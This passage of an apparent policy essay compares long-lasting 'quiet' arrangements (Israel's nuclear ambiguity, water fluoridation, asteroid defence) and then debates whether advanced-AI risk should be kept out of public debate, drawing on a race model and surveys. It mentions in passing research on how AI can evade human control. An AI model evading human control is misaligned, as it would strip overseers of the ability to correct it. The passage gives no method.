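On 26 September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. No written record of the meeting is available. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a nuclear weapon, declare one or make the programme visible. The White House then stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the treaty. The United States also ended its secret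 annual visits to Israel's Dimona reactor, where the last team had complained that it could not examine the site fully.

Both governments gained from this. Israel kept a deterrent and its supply of American aircraft. The United States avoided a confrontation with a friend and did not have to defend an exception while it urged other countries to sign the treaty. Kissinger still worried about the weapons. In a July 1969 memorandum quoted in the History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, he told Nixon that the Israelis were probably more likely than almost anyone else to use them. But he thought the United States might have to settle for keeping Israel's possession from becoming an established international fact. Arab governments benefited too, because an Israeli announcement would have pressured them to build a bomb or seek protection from Moscow.

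In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* published photographs and a detailed description of Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, supplied by Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there. Experts who studied his evidence estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the story ran, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

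The understanding survived Vanunu's exposure of the secret because it required only that Israel not declare its weapons and that the United States not press it to. Vanunu could not force either government to acknowledge the weapons, and a president who reacted would have started the quarrel that Nixon had avoided. American laws restricting aid to countries that engaged in some nuclear activities gave Washington another reason not to establish the facts.

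The policy also survived a slip in 2006, when Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appeared to list Israel among the nuclear powers on German television. His office denied that anything had changed. The *New Yorker* reported in 2018 that American presidents from Bill Clinton onwards had signed letters that Israeli officials understood as a promise not to press them about the weapons. Each new president therefore had a chance to end the arrangement but renewed it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites to keep Iran from building a bomb. That September the Associated Press published satellite images of major construction at Dimona, and Israel did not comment. As of 2026 no Israeli government has formally acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

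The silence made it harder for officials to do their jobs. Two senior American diplomats asked in vain for a record of what Nixon and Meir had agreed, and Kissinger wrote on one of the requests that he had never seen such a record. In June 1970 an official on the State Department's Israeli desk was trying to arrange another visit to Dimona, apparently unaware that the visits had ended. In 1975 a congressman asked what the department knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. The CIA was willing to acknowledge that it believed Israel had them, but the State Department wanted a much vaguer answer, partly because a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact". Congress was voting on aid to Israel without information that the government could have provided.

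The historian Avner Cohen, who wrote the 2006 article with William Burr, argues in his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret* that the policy also harms Israeli democracy. Military censors restrict what journalists can write, so newspapers attribute statements about the bomb to "foreign sources". Parliament provides little oversight, and citizens have few ways to question the safety of a reactor that dates from the early 1960s.

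Arms control has suffered too, because a country can't negotiate limits on weapons it doesn't admit to having. In 1995 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and a dispute over how to pursue this helped cause their 2015 review conference to fail. Israel's restraint may have made it easier for Egypt to join the treaty in 1981. But Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued secret nuclear programmes, so Israel's silence did not prevent other countries in the region from trying to get the bomb.

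### Fluoride in the water

In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to reduce tooth decay. By 2022 about 63% of Americans had fluoridated water. Federal health officials recommended the practice, but states and communities decided whether to adopt it. The American Dental Association (2025), which supports fluoridation, says they could do so by law, regulation, local ordinance or referendum.

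How a city decided on fluoridation made a large difference to the outcome. Voters rejected it in roughly three out of five referendums in the 1950s and 1960s, while many councils adopted it with little fuss. In a 1969 book comparing hundreds of American cities, the sociologists Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal concluded that "broad popular participation" meant defeat for fluoridation, as Brian Martin recounts in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*.

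This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of asking voters, because a town is more likely to hold a referendum if opponents have already organised. Some towns where the council decided might well have voted yes. But in some places voters rejected fluoridation after their council had approved it. Flagstaff, Arizona, fluoridated its water from 1974 until 1976, when residents overturned the council's decision, according to American City & County's *Q&A/Flagstaff tackles sensitive water issue again*. In Portland, Oregon, the council approved fluoridation in September 2012 and voters rejected it the following May. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country* reports that voters in Wichita, Kansas, rejected it in 1964, 1978 and 2012.

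Supporters often treated these defeats as evidence that voters were ignorant. Vaz recalls in *Fluoride in the Water and the Paranoid Style* that the historian Richard Hofstadter wrote in 1964 that fluoridation had been "catnip for cranks of all kinds", though he conceded that evidence of harm might emerge one day. Martin argues that public opposition does not necessarily mean that education or democracy has failed.

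The case for fluoridating water is weaker than when most councils adopted it. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. It could not determine whether 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level American water systems aim for, has any effect. That year a federal judge ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to address the possible risk. Neither the programme's conclusion nor the order shows that fluoridated water at the recommended level harms children, but the benefit has also shrunk because most people now use fluoride toothpaste.

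In March 2025 Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed in May. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal health secretary and a longtime critic of fluoridation, praised Utah and said he would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop recommending it. Similar bills in Kentucky and Louisiana did not pass that year. Utah's law made fluoride tablets easier to get as a substitute, but in October 2025 the Food and Drug Administration moved to restrict such products for young children.

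The effect on teeth will take years to measure. Calgary, in Canada, stopped fluoridating its water in 2011. About seven years later, 65% of its seven-year-olds had tooth decay, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had continued.

Decades of quiet adoption left fluoridation with fewer defenders than it might have had. Many people don't know whether their water contains fluoride or whether it has spared them a cavity. The American Dental Association says communities most often stop fluoridating when a small, vocal and well-organised group frightens voters. The association is a party to the dispute, but if it is right, few voters firmly support fluoridation. Dentists and health officials were left to do most of the defending, and their support helped less once a critic of fluoridation ran the federal health department.

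But some voters did defend fluoridation. In 2011 commissioners in Pinellas County, Florida, voted to stop adding fluoride. Voters removed two of them the next year, and the new commission restored it. In 2021, 62% of Calgary's voters chose to bring fluoride back after seeing what happened without it. Open consent did not protect fluoridation in Utah, where the state's ban overrode Salt Lake and Davis counties, whose voters had approved it in 2000. Opponents had spent decades fighting fluoridation town by town before they found that a state legislature could end it across the whole state.

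### How asteroids became respectable

In 1981 NASA sponsored a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on whether an asteroid or comet could threaten civilisation. The participants concluded that the risk was small but real, and drafted a 90-page report, but it was never published. Chapman, an astronomer who had helped write the draft, investigated a rumour that NASA had held it back because it discussed using nuclear explosives in space. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), he concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it.

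Ridicule was a more persistent problem. In an article quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who later headed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, recalled a "giggle factor". People would laugh and ask when the last impact had been. The organisers of a 1988 conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present danger, partly because they feared it would distract from rational discussion of the past. Columnists mocked Vice-President Dan Quayle for taking the subject seriously.

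Congress told NASA in 1990 to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. A committee under Morrison proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The telescopes would find about 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide over 25 years.

A second group met at Los Alamos in 1992 to discuss deflection, and the organisers kept reporters out. The participants included Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and reporters suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Chapman thinks excluding them made this suspicion worse. NASA then printed few copies of the two groups' reports and issued no press releases, partly out of embarrassment and partly because the official in charge thought asteroid searches competed with the basic research he preferred.

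In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Before the impacts had finished, Congress asked NASA how it would find the most dangerous asteroids. The Planetary Report dates the goal of finding 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within a decade to 1994. The subject's reputation improved, but funding was slower to follow. Shoemaker's new committee proposed a ten-year search that would cost about $60 million, and in August 1995 NASA recommended against starting it.

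Asteroid impacts got more publicity in 1998. In March astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, but withdrew the warning the next day. Two Hollywood films about impacts were due that summer. At a hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger, and the agency soon promised to roughly double its spending on searches. By 2011 astronomers had found more than 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids.

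The claim that officials handled asteroids without popular demand is therefore only partly true. The issue did not decide any election, and a few scientists and congressional staff did much of the work. But NASA moved slowly until it came under pressure from publicity and Congress. In the late 1990s it paid only a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, one of the main search programmes, and private donors paid most of the rest. Low public attention probably still slows the work. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers have still found fewer than half. A space telescope that would speed up the search will not launch before September 2027.

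### The odds on 2024 YR4

Asteroid searches have never depended on secrecy. Observers send their measurements to a public database, and centres in the United States and Europe use them to calculate and publish the odds of an impact. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, its first impact warning outside an exercise. It put the chance of an impact at 1.3%.

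NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records that the estimated chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% on 24 February.

Such changes are normal. Early measurements can show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide band. Suppose that every position in a band W kilometres wide is equally likely and that the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres across, lies inside it. The chance of an impact is then

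P = 12,700 / W

If an asteroid could pass anywhere in a band 1.27 million kilometres wide that includes the Earth, its chance of hitting is 1%. When better measurements narrow the band to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If later measurements put the Earth outside the band, the chance drops almost to zero. The chance can therefore rise for weeks even when the asteroid is going to miss.

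Openness helped astronomers as well as the public. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a NASA-commissioned review, Borzych (2025) counted more than 500 published observations from at least 63 observatories and other facilities. An amateur in Japan helped confirm the discovery, and three centres checked one another's calculations. Secrecy would have been impractical anyway. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale astronomers use to rate impact risks, told Griffin in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that anyone can look at the sky.

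NASA did hold some things back. It made few public statements at first because it did not want to dramatise odds that would probably fall. A senior official asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit, and NASA decided not to publicise early work on deflecting it. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map anyway, and a newspaper redrew it and wrongly added several countries. An official map might have prevented that error, although NASA worried that any map would make an impact seem more likely than it was. The European Space Agency released more information sooner, and a few news outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was not doing much.

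Borzych called the episode a public relations success and found the reporting mostly accurate. Journalists commonly asked why the odds kept changing. This evidence comes from news articles, emails and interviews with specialists, so it is a better guide to the press than to what people believed. Other impressions vary. Scientific American described an "increasingly befuddled public", while The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* called the asteroid a welcome distraction from other news. Karl (2023) had argued in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies* that people would not panic at such a warning. The response to 2024 YR4 is consistent with that, but the possible impact was almost eight years away and nobody had reason to flee.

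In 1989, according to Chapman, a Chinese news agency was less careful. It mistranslated an American report and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China. The agency withdrew the story within hours, but American newspapers reported that some people had panicked.

Repeated alarms may also wear out the public's patience. Binzel expected some people to be annoyed that astronomers had worried them about 2024 YR4, and called this "the price for honesty". After the danger to the Earth had passed, the asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, until *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) excluded it. New telescopes may find ten times as many near-Earth objects, so more scares are likely. *Preventing and correcting spread of misinformation about near-Earth objects* (Boslough, Brown and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could die in a real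 emergency if they distrust the models behind an evacuation plan. Astronomers can't avoid that risk by keeping quiet, because they would then leave rumours unanswered.

### What the lasting cases have in common

British beef is a useful contrast, because a comparison of lasting cases alone can't show what makes them different.

| Case | Who could end it | Who gains from silence | Visible victims | Effect of a leak or scare | How long it lasted |
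|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's nuclear ambiguity | Mainly two governments | Israel, the United States and some Arab governments | Few | Vanunu's disclosure changed no policy | Since 1969 |
| Fluoridation | Thousands of councils, plus voters and state legislatures | Officials who want to avoid a fight | None that most people recognise | Safety fears led to local defeats and helped to bring about two state bans | Since 1945, but over in Utah and Florida |
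| Asteroid defence | Congress and NASA, by cutting funds | Almost nobody | None from a large impact so far | The comet and the 1998 false alarm brought more support | Serious searches since the 1990s |
| Reassurance about British beef | Ministers, scientists and the press | Ministers and the beef industry | Young people with a fatal disease | The 1996 announcement ended it | About nine years |

In the lasting cases, the people who could end the arrangement usually had little to gain from doing so. Israeli and American leaders both benefited from ambiguity about Israel's nuclear weapons, and nobody would benefit from an asteroid impact. Fluoridation became vulnerable once its opponents had allies in state legislatures and the federal government. British ministers also had strong reasons to keep telling people that beef was safe, but could not once doctors had identified patients with a new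 disease. An arrangement therefore seems to last only if it has no powerful opponents and no recognisable victims.

A leak also did little damage when it revealed nothing people needed to act on. By 1986 most governments already assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Asteroid odds and fluoridation decisions were public, so they could not leak. This may be why the number of people involved mattered less in these cases than the models of breakdown predict, since those models concern secrets. Asteroid defence is the least quiet of these arrangements and the least threatened by publicity.

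Three lasting cases can't show that any of these conditions matters, because the cases could easily share one by chance. Suppose a researcher considers ten conditions, each unrelated to survival and present in half of all quiet arrangements. The chance that all three cases share a particular condition is 1/8. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the cases share at least one is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

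The cases also differ from one another. Israel kept silent about a weapon, local officials avoided votes on fluoridation, and astronomers struggled to get attention. The arrangements that have lasted so far may still end. As recently as 2020, fluoridation had been spreading for 75 years and no state had banned it.

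## Should the risks of advanced AI be kept out of public debate?

For years, most people who feared an AI catastrophe published their arguments openly but addressed them to researchers, officials and a few wealthy donors. This restraint, which never became a pact of silence like the one Szilard wanted, weakened in 2023, when hundreds of prominent scientists and executives publicly warned of human extinction. Some campaigners say it has never fully ended, and others think it should have lasted longer.

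### Speaking to experts

The idea that advanced AI could be dangerous was never secret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the institute now called MIRI, wrote on public websites about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. But the most deliberate outreach was to experts. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly. According to *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about the period, people building AI and people afraid of it had mostly not talked to each other, and each group thought the other crazy or reckless. The guests included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later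 that year. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI beneficial and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction.

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research by default, partly because the research might help others build dangerous systems.

Advocates of restraint argued in essays and online discussions that a small audience would make it easier to explain the subject accurately and keep it out of party politics. If the public split over AI safety, they expected one party to become hard to work with and policy to absorb the other's ideology. They also thought that voters tend to care about dangers that affect their daily lives, and that the dangers of AI might not do so until it was too late. Lobbying officials seemed quicker than persuading millions of people.

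They also worried that people would understand that AI could be extremely powerful but not why its makers might lose control of it, which is harder to grasp. Someone who accepts only the first point may conclude that their own country or company must build it before a rival does. National security officials seemed especially likely to react this way. Some writers therefore encouraged people to talk about AI risk, provided they gave enough detail to explain why the builders themselves would be in danger.

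Restraint also affected which policies people discussed. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who had written MIRI's report on Szilard, complained that people who worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down without examining it.

By then ChatGPT had been out for a month, and millions of people were seeing what AI could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so officials who raised the subject could now cite the companies' chief executives. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that people were soon discussing extinction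 in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November.

Others wanted less talk of extinction because they thought it distracted from the harm AI was already doing. That June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks.

Many groups that had focused on experts then began to address the public. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of its technical research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a San Francisco Bay Area event on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, had left Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI can evade human control. He had since decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people who could explain it.

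### Warnings that attracted builders

The attention hazard is easier to document for AI than for most technologies, because some founders of the leading companies have described what influenced them. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called him "critical in the decision" to start it. Altman wrote this in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, but he gave similar reasons in a May 2015 email to Musk that later came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. A few months earlier he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and recommended Bostrom's book.

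Advocates of restraint had feared this reaction. Windows Central reported a similar account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded the company because they feared Hassabis might become a dictator by controlling advanced AI. Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI in 2015, but Sutskever expressed the same fear in a 2017 email to Musk. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety. Warnings therefore probably contributed to the founding of at least two of the leading AI companies.

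The case of DeepMind is weaker. Its founders already wanted to build human-level AI, so Yudkowsky at most helped them find money. The investor was Peter Thiel, who was comfortable with the investment partly because it was clearly contrarian, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google started its own deep-learning team in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* appeared. Without the warnings, there would probably still have been a race, but perhaps with fewer companies and a later start.

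Some critics go further and claim that talk of doom brought in the investment that followed. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* says that terrified investors "sprayed money" at AI companies to avoid missing out, but offers no evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment and concern about extinction. The best-known public warnings came after ChatGPT, which supports this explanation.

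These cases are a problem for advocates of restraint. Altman and Musk heard about superintelligence without a mass campaign, because they read a book and knew people who worked on the subject. They also had the money or connections to start a company. Speaking to experts and donors therefore took the warning to the people most able to act on it in the wrong way. Szilard faced the same difficulty, since the physicists he had to warn were the ones who could do the experiments. By 2023 every large technology company knew that advanced AI might be possible, so a public warning could no longer give them the idea, though it might still persuade a government to start a national project.

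### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

In a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple model to ask what makes a race to build AI more dangerous. Each of n teams has a skill x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

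Suppose that everyone can see everyone's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, while losing gives it s(1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, and the most caution that the leader can afford is

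s = Δ / e

If teams know only their own skill, the winner's caution is x / (1 + e(n − 1)). If they don't know even that, everyone chooses μ / (ne). In all three cases caution can't exceed 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Skill from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Skill from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 56% |
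| Everyone's skill | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded, to their surprise, that information increases the risk. In the first example, learning about the rival raises the danger from 33% to 42%, because two teams that discover they are close both cut corners. In the second, it lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because the follower minds losing less and a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful. Both examples are safest when teams know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own, but that is hardly possible for a company that tests its own models.

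The effect of extra competitors is more consistent. If skill runs from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%, whether teams know only their own skill or everyone's. A warning that leads someone to found another company can therefore increase the danger, even if the founder wants to be careful.

However, the model is about what teams know of one another's skill, and they learn little about that from a warning about extinction. They learn much more from the test scores companies publish to attract customers. The model also assumes every team already understands how its caution affects the chance of disaster. A real company may be overconfident, and a warning that corrected this would make it more careful. The model therefore gives a reason to be discreet about who is ahead and to avoid encouraging new entrants, but little reason to keep the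 danger itself out of public debate.

### Leicht's case for precision

Fear of a partisan split has some basis. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey that asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. A significant share saw it as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and these beliefs already matched people's political preferences. Politicians could notice and exploit that pattern whatever AI safety groups do.

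*Seductive Salience*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, argues that public attention brings political force but makes policy less precise, whether or not the parties take opposite sides. Once an AI issue gets a lot of attention, the fate of a proposal depends more on the general mood than on its merits. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI. Politicians will connect AI to the causes they already care about, so a critic of corporations will treat it as a story about corporations.

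Leicht argues that the public would also focus on the wrong things. The benefits of AI are spread thinly across the economy, while a factory or office that lays people off makes the news. The gravest risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons or unpredictable behaviour by advanced models, may give little visible warning. Many people who dislike AI also think it is a scam, and so don't expect it to become powerful enough to be dangerous.

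Leicht does not want to keep every issue out of public debate. Redistributing income after job losses, for example, would need strong public backing. Public attention also helps block proposals, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. Attempts in Congress to bar states from regulating AI failed after objections from people as different as Nashville artists and guests on the right-wing programme *War Room*. Leicht advises people to prepare good policies in advance for issues that will attract public attention anyway. Someone worried about jobs might persuade populist politicians that a higher corporate tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI use, and work better.

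Leicht would keep safety rules for the most advanced models and international treaties out of public debate. In these areas a slightly wrong policy may be worse than none. A heavy-handed rule might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where outsiders have less influence over them. Leicht suggests that industry and safety groups use their political money to persuade politicians to talk about other subjects, which should be easy as long as they have no stake in this one.

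Keeping the risks of advanced AI out of public debate would delay the public's say, and Leicht admits to losing sleep over it. Leicht responds with the usual defence of Secret Congress, that voters can judge the record at the next presidential election. That defence is weak when a mistake is irreversible, because an election can't undo it.

Evidence generally suggests that organised business gains most from quiet politics. Leicht replies that AI safety groups are better placed than small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because they have money, good ideas and access to policymakers. That is a fair point about the United States, but these groups still need companies to accept rules that burden them. Leicht argues that companies have a reason to accept such rules because safety advocates will otherwise turn to the public, which will demand something worse. This threat works only if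 companies believe it, so quiet negotiators may need someone to campaign publicly, or at least to be visibly able to.

People who are very pessimistic have another reason to disagree. Suppose a quiet compromise is certain to remove 40% of a risk, while a public campaign has a one in five chance of removing 90% and otherwise removes nothing. The compromise removes more risk on average, since the campaign's average is only 18%. But someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain unless at least 80% of the risk is removed will prefer the campaign, because only the campaign could remove that much. Leicht acknowledges that such people may reasonably want to gamble. Much of the disagreement over publicity is therefore about how bad things will be if policy improves only a little.

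### Alfour and the British lawmakers

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's programme of briefings for lawmakers, published an essay attacking the AI safety community for avoiding discussion of extinction risk. He argued that for a decade the community had kept producing clever alternatives to telling the public and politicians plainly what it feared. In his view, each alternative was defensible on its own, but together they meant that most people first heard about the risk only after the AI race was under way. He blamed fear of seeming extreme, friendships and money that tied the community to AI companies, and a culture that rewarded sophisticated plans.

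The essay divides political work into getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something to do. It argues that most policy groups worry about persuasion, and so about looking respectable, even though persuasion is the easiest step because people naturally want to stay alive. Most lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence. Policy experts had warned the group that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction and binding regulation, and advised it to focus on current issues. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. The House of Lords held two debates on related subjects in January 2026.

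A critic replying to the essay counted the supporters and found that only about 35 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members and makes most of the important decisions. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had given a speech on superintelligence. The rest had said nothing about AI or had talked about topics such as deepfakes and data centres. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion that month on chatbots that imitate human relationships. Another reader pointed out that signing a vague statement is much easier than passing a law that costs companies money.

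The text that lawmakers supported was also fairly cautious about extinction. It said that Nobel prize winners, scientists and company heads had called the risk a global priority, so lawmakers could sign it without having a view on how likely extinction was. It went further on policy and asked for binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

Alfour answered that the essay was meant to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, not to measure ControlAI's impact. The signatures support that narrower claim well. Thirty-five MPs put their names to a statement about extinction, with no sign that it damaged them. The number is less useful for comparing ControlAI with groups that work on testing models or funding government researchers, because nobody knows what those groups would have achieved with the same effort. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are also probably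 more sympathetic than those who don't. An amendment or a vote would be better evidence of impact than more signatures.

Alfour also argues, as he did in the 2023 essay with Leahy, that hiding a belief in extinction risk is dishonest, whether or not candour works. Another critic made a similar complaint about ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes, which Alfour says helped to get the organisation going. The critic accused ControlAI of exaggerating the harm of deepfakes in order to slow AI down. Alfour rejected this and said that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent whatever they think about extinction.

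### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in the *Nature* editorial. In three experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five headlines about one subject: catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a uniform style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

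Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop was of borderline statistical significance and did not recur in the third. In the third, where everyone rated all the risks, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

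These results are good evidence against the idea that a person who hears about extinction stops caring about bias, but weaker evidence about politics. People who rate risks one at a time can be more worried about all of them, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Reading five headlines is also different from hearing about extinction for years.

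### What moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk to the public about something other than extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved many viewers despite these obstacles. They think it did so because Hiroshima had happened and many people still remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has seen AI take over.

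An October 2025 survey of 1,063 American adults tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first and those about children also did well, while those about extinction came last. The abstract says extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the fuller results show it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

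This method forces people to choose between messages, so it separates them better than asking for ratings. But it shows only how the messages compare, and the order would look the same whether all of them were persuasive or none were. It also records what people find compelling rather than what they do. In focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem with politics.

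A British trial, reported in March 2026 by the research group Social Change Lab, came closer to measuring action. Its 3,467 adult participants each read about one of several AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Job losses did much worse than in the American test, which may reflect the country, the wording or the measure. Extinction came last in both, so it is probably a poor choice for starting a mass movement. Neither study shows how to persuade government ministers, who can do more about the risk than petitioners can.

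*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that seems to favour restraint most. In late 2024 the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI, automation and work. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an invented politician, and the others read none. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

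Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Willingness to sign any petition was 45% without a statement, and fell by 3 points among people who read the optimistic statement and 3.5 among those who read the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, and that politicians are therefore sensible to hesitate.

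That conclusion does not apply to warnings, because the pessimistic statement increased support for government action and had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements probably reassured some people who would otherwise have signed. The statements were also about jobs rather than extinction. A follow-up with 2,991 participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. Only around 3% of the full sample actually signed a petition.

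The experiment's results are somewhat reassuring for those who fear polarisation. The statements tended to weaken people's existing views, and those willing to sign a petition moved towards the balanced one. But the politician was invented, and voters may react differently to a leader they already love or hate, as American voters did when they heard about geoengineering from their own party.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the gravest risks. Laws do sometimes grow beyond the harm that prompted them. The death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen a lot of self-harm material online, helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023, and the government later moved to extend it to AI chatbots. But that extension still concerns what users see. Rules for the most advanced models would have to cover how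 companies train and use them internally, sometimes before the public has access. Parents angry about a chatbot may not ask for such rules unless somebody tells them about the larger danger.

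## What happened to AI policy once voters began to care?

Leicht expects public attention to make AI policy less precise, while Alfour thinks lawmakers will take the danger seriously once somebody explains it plainly. Culpepper's research implies that business loses power when voters start to care, and the idea of Secret Congress implies that the parties then find it harder to cooperate. Events in the United States in 2025 and 2026 offer a test of all four predictions, because in about a year AI went from an issue few Americans mentioned to one that candidates for governor campaigned on. The test is rough because other things also changed that year, including what AI systems could do.

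### How much voters cared

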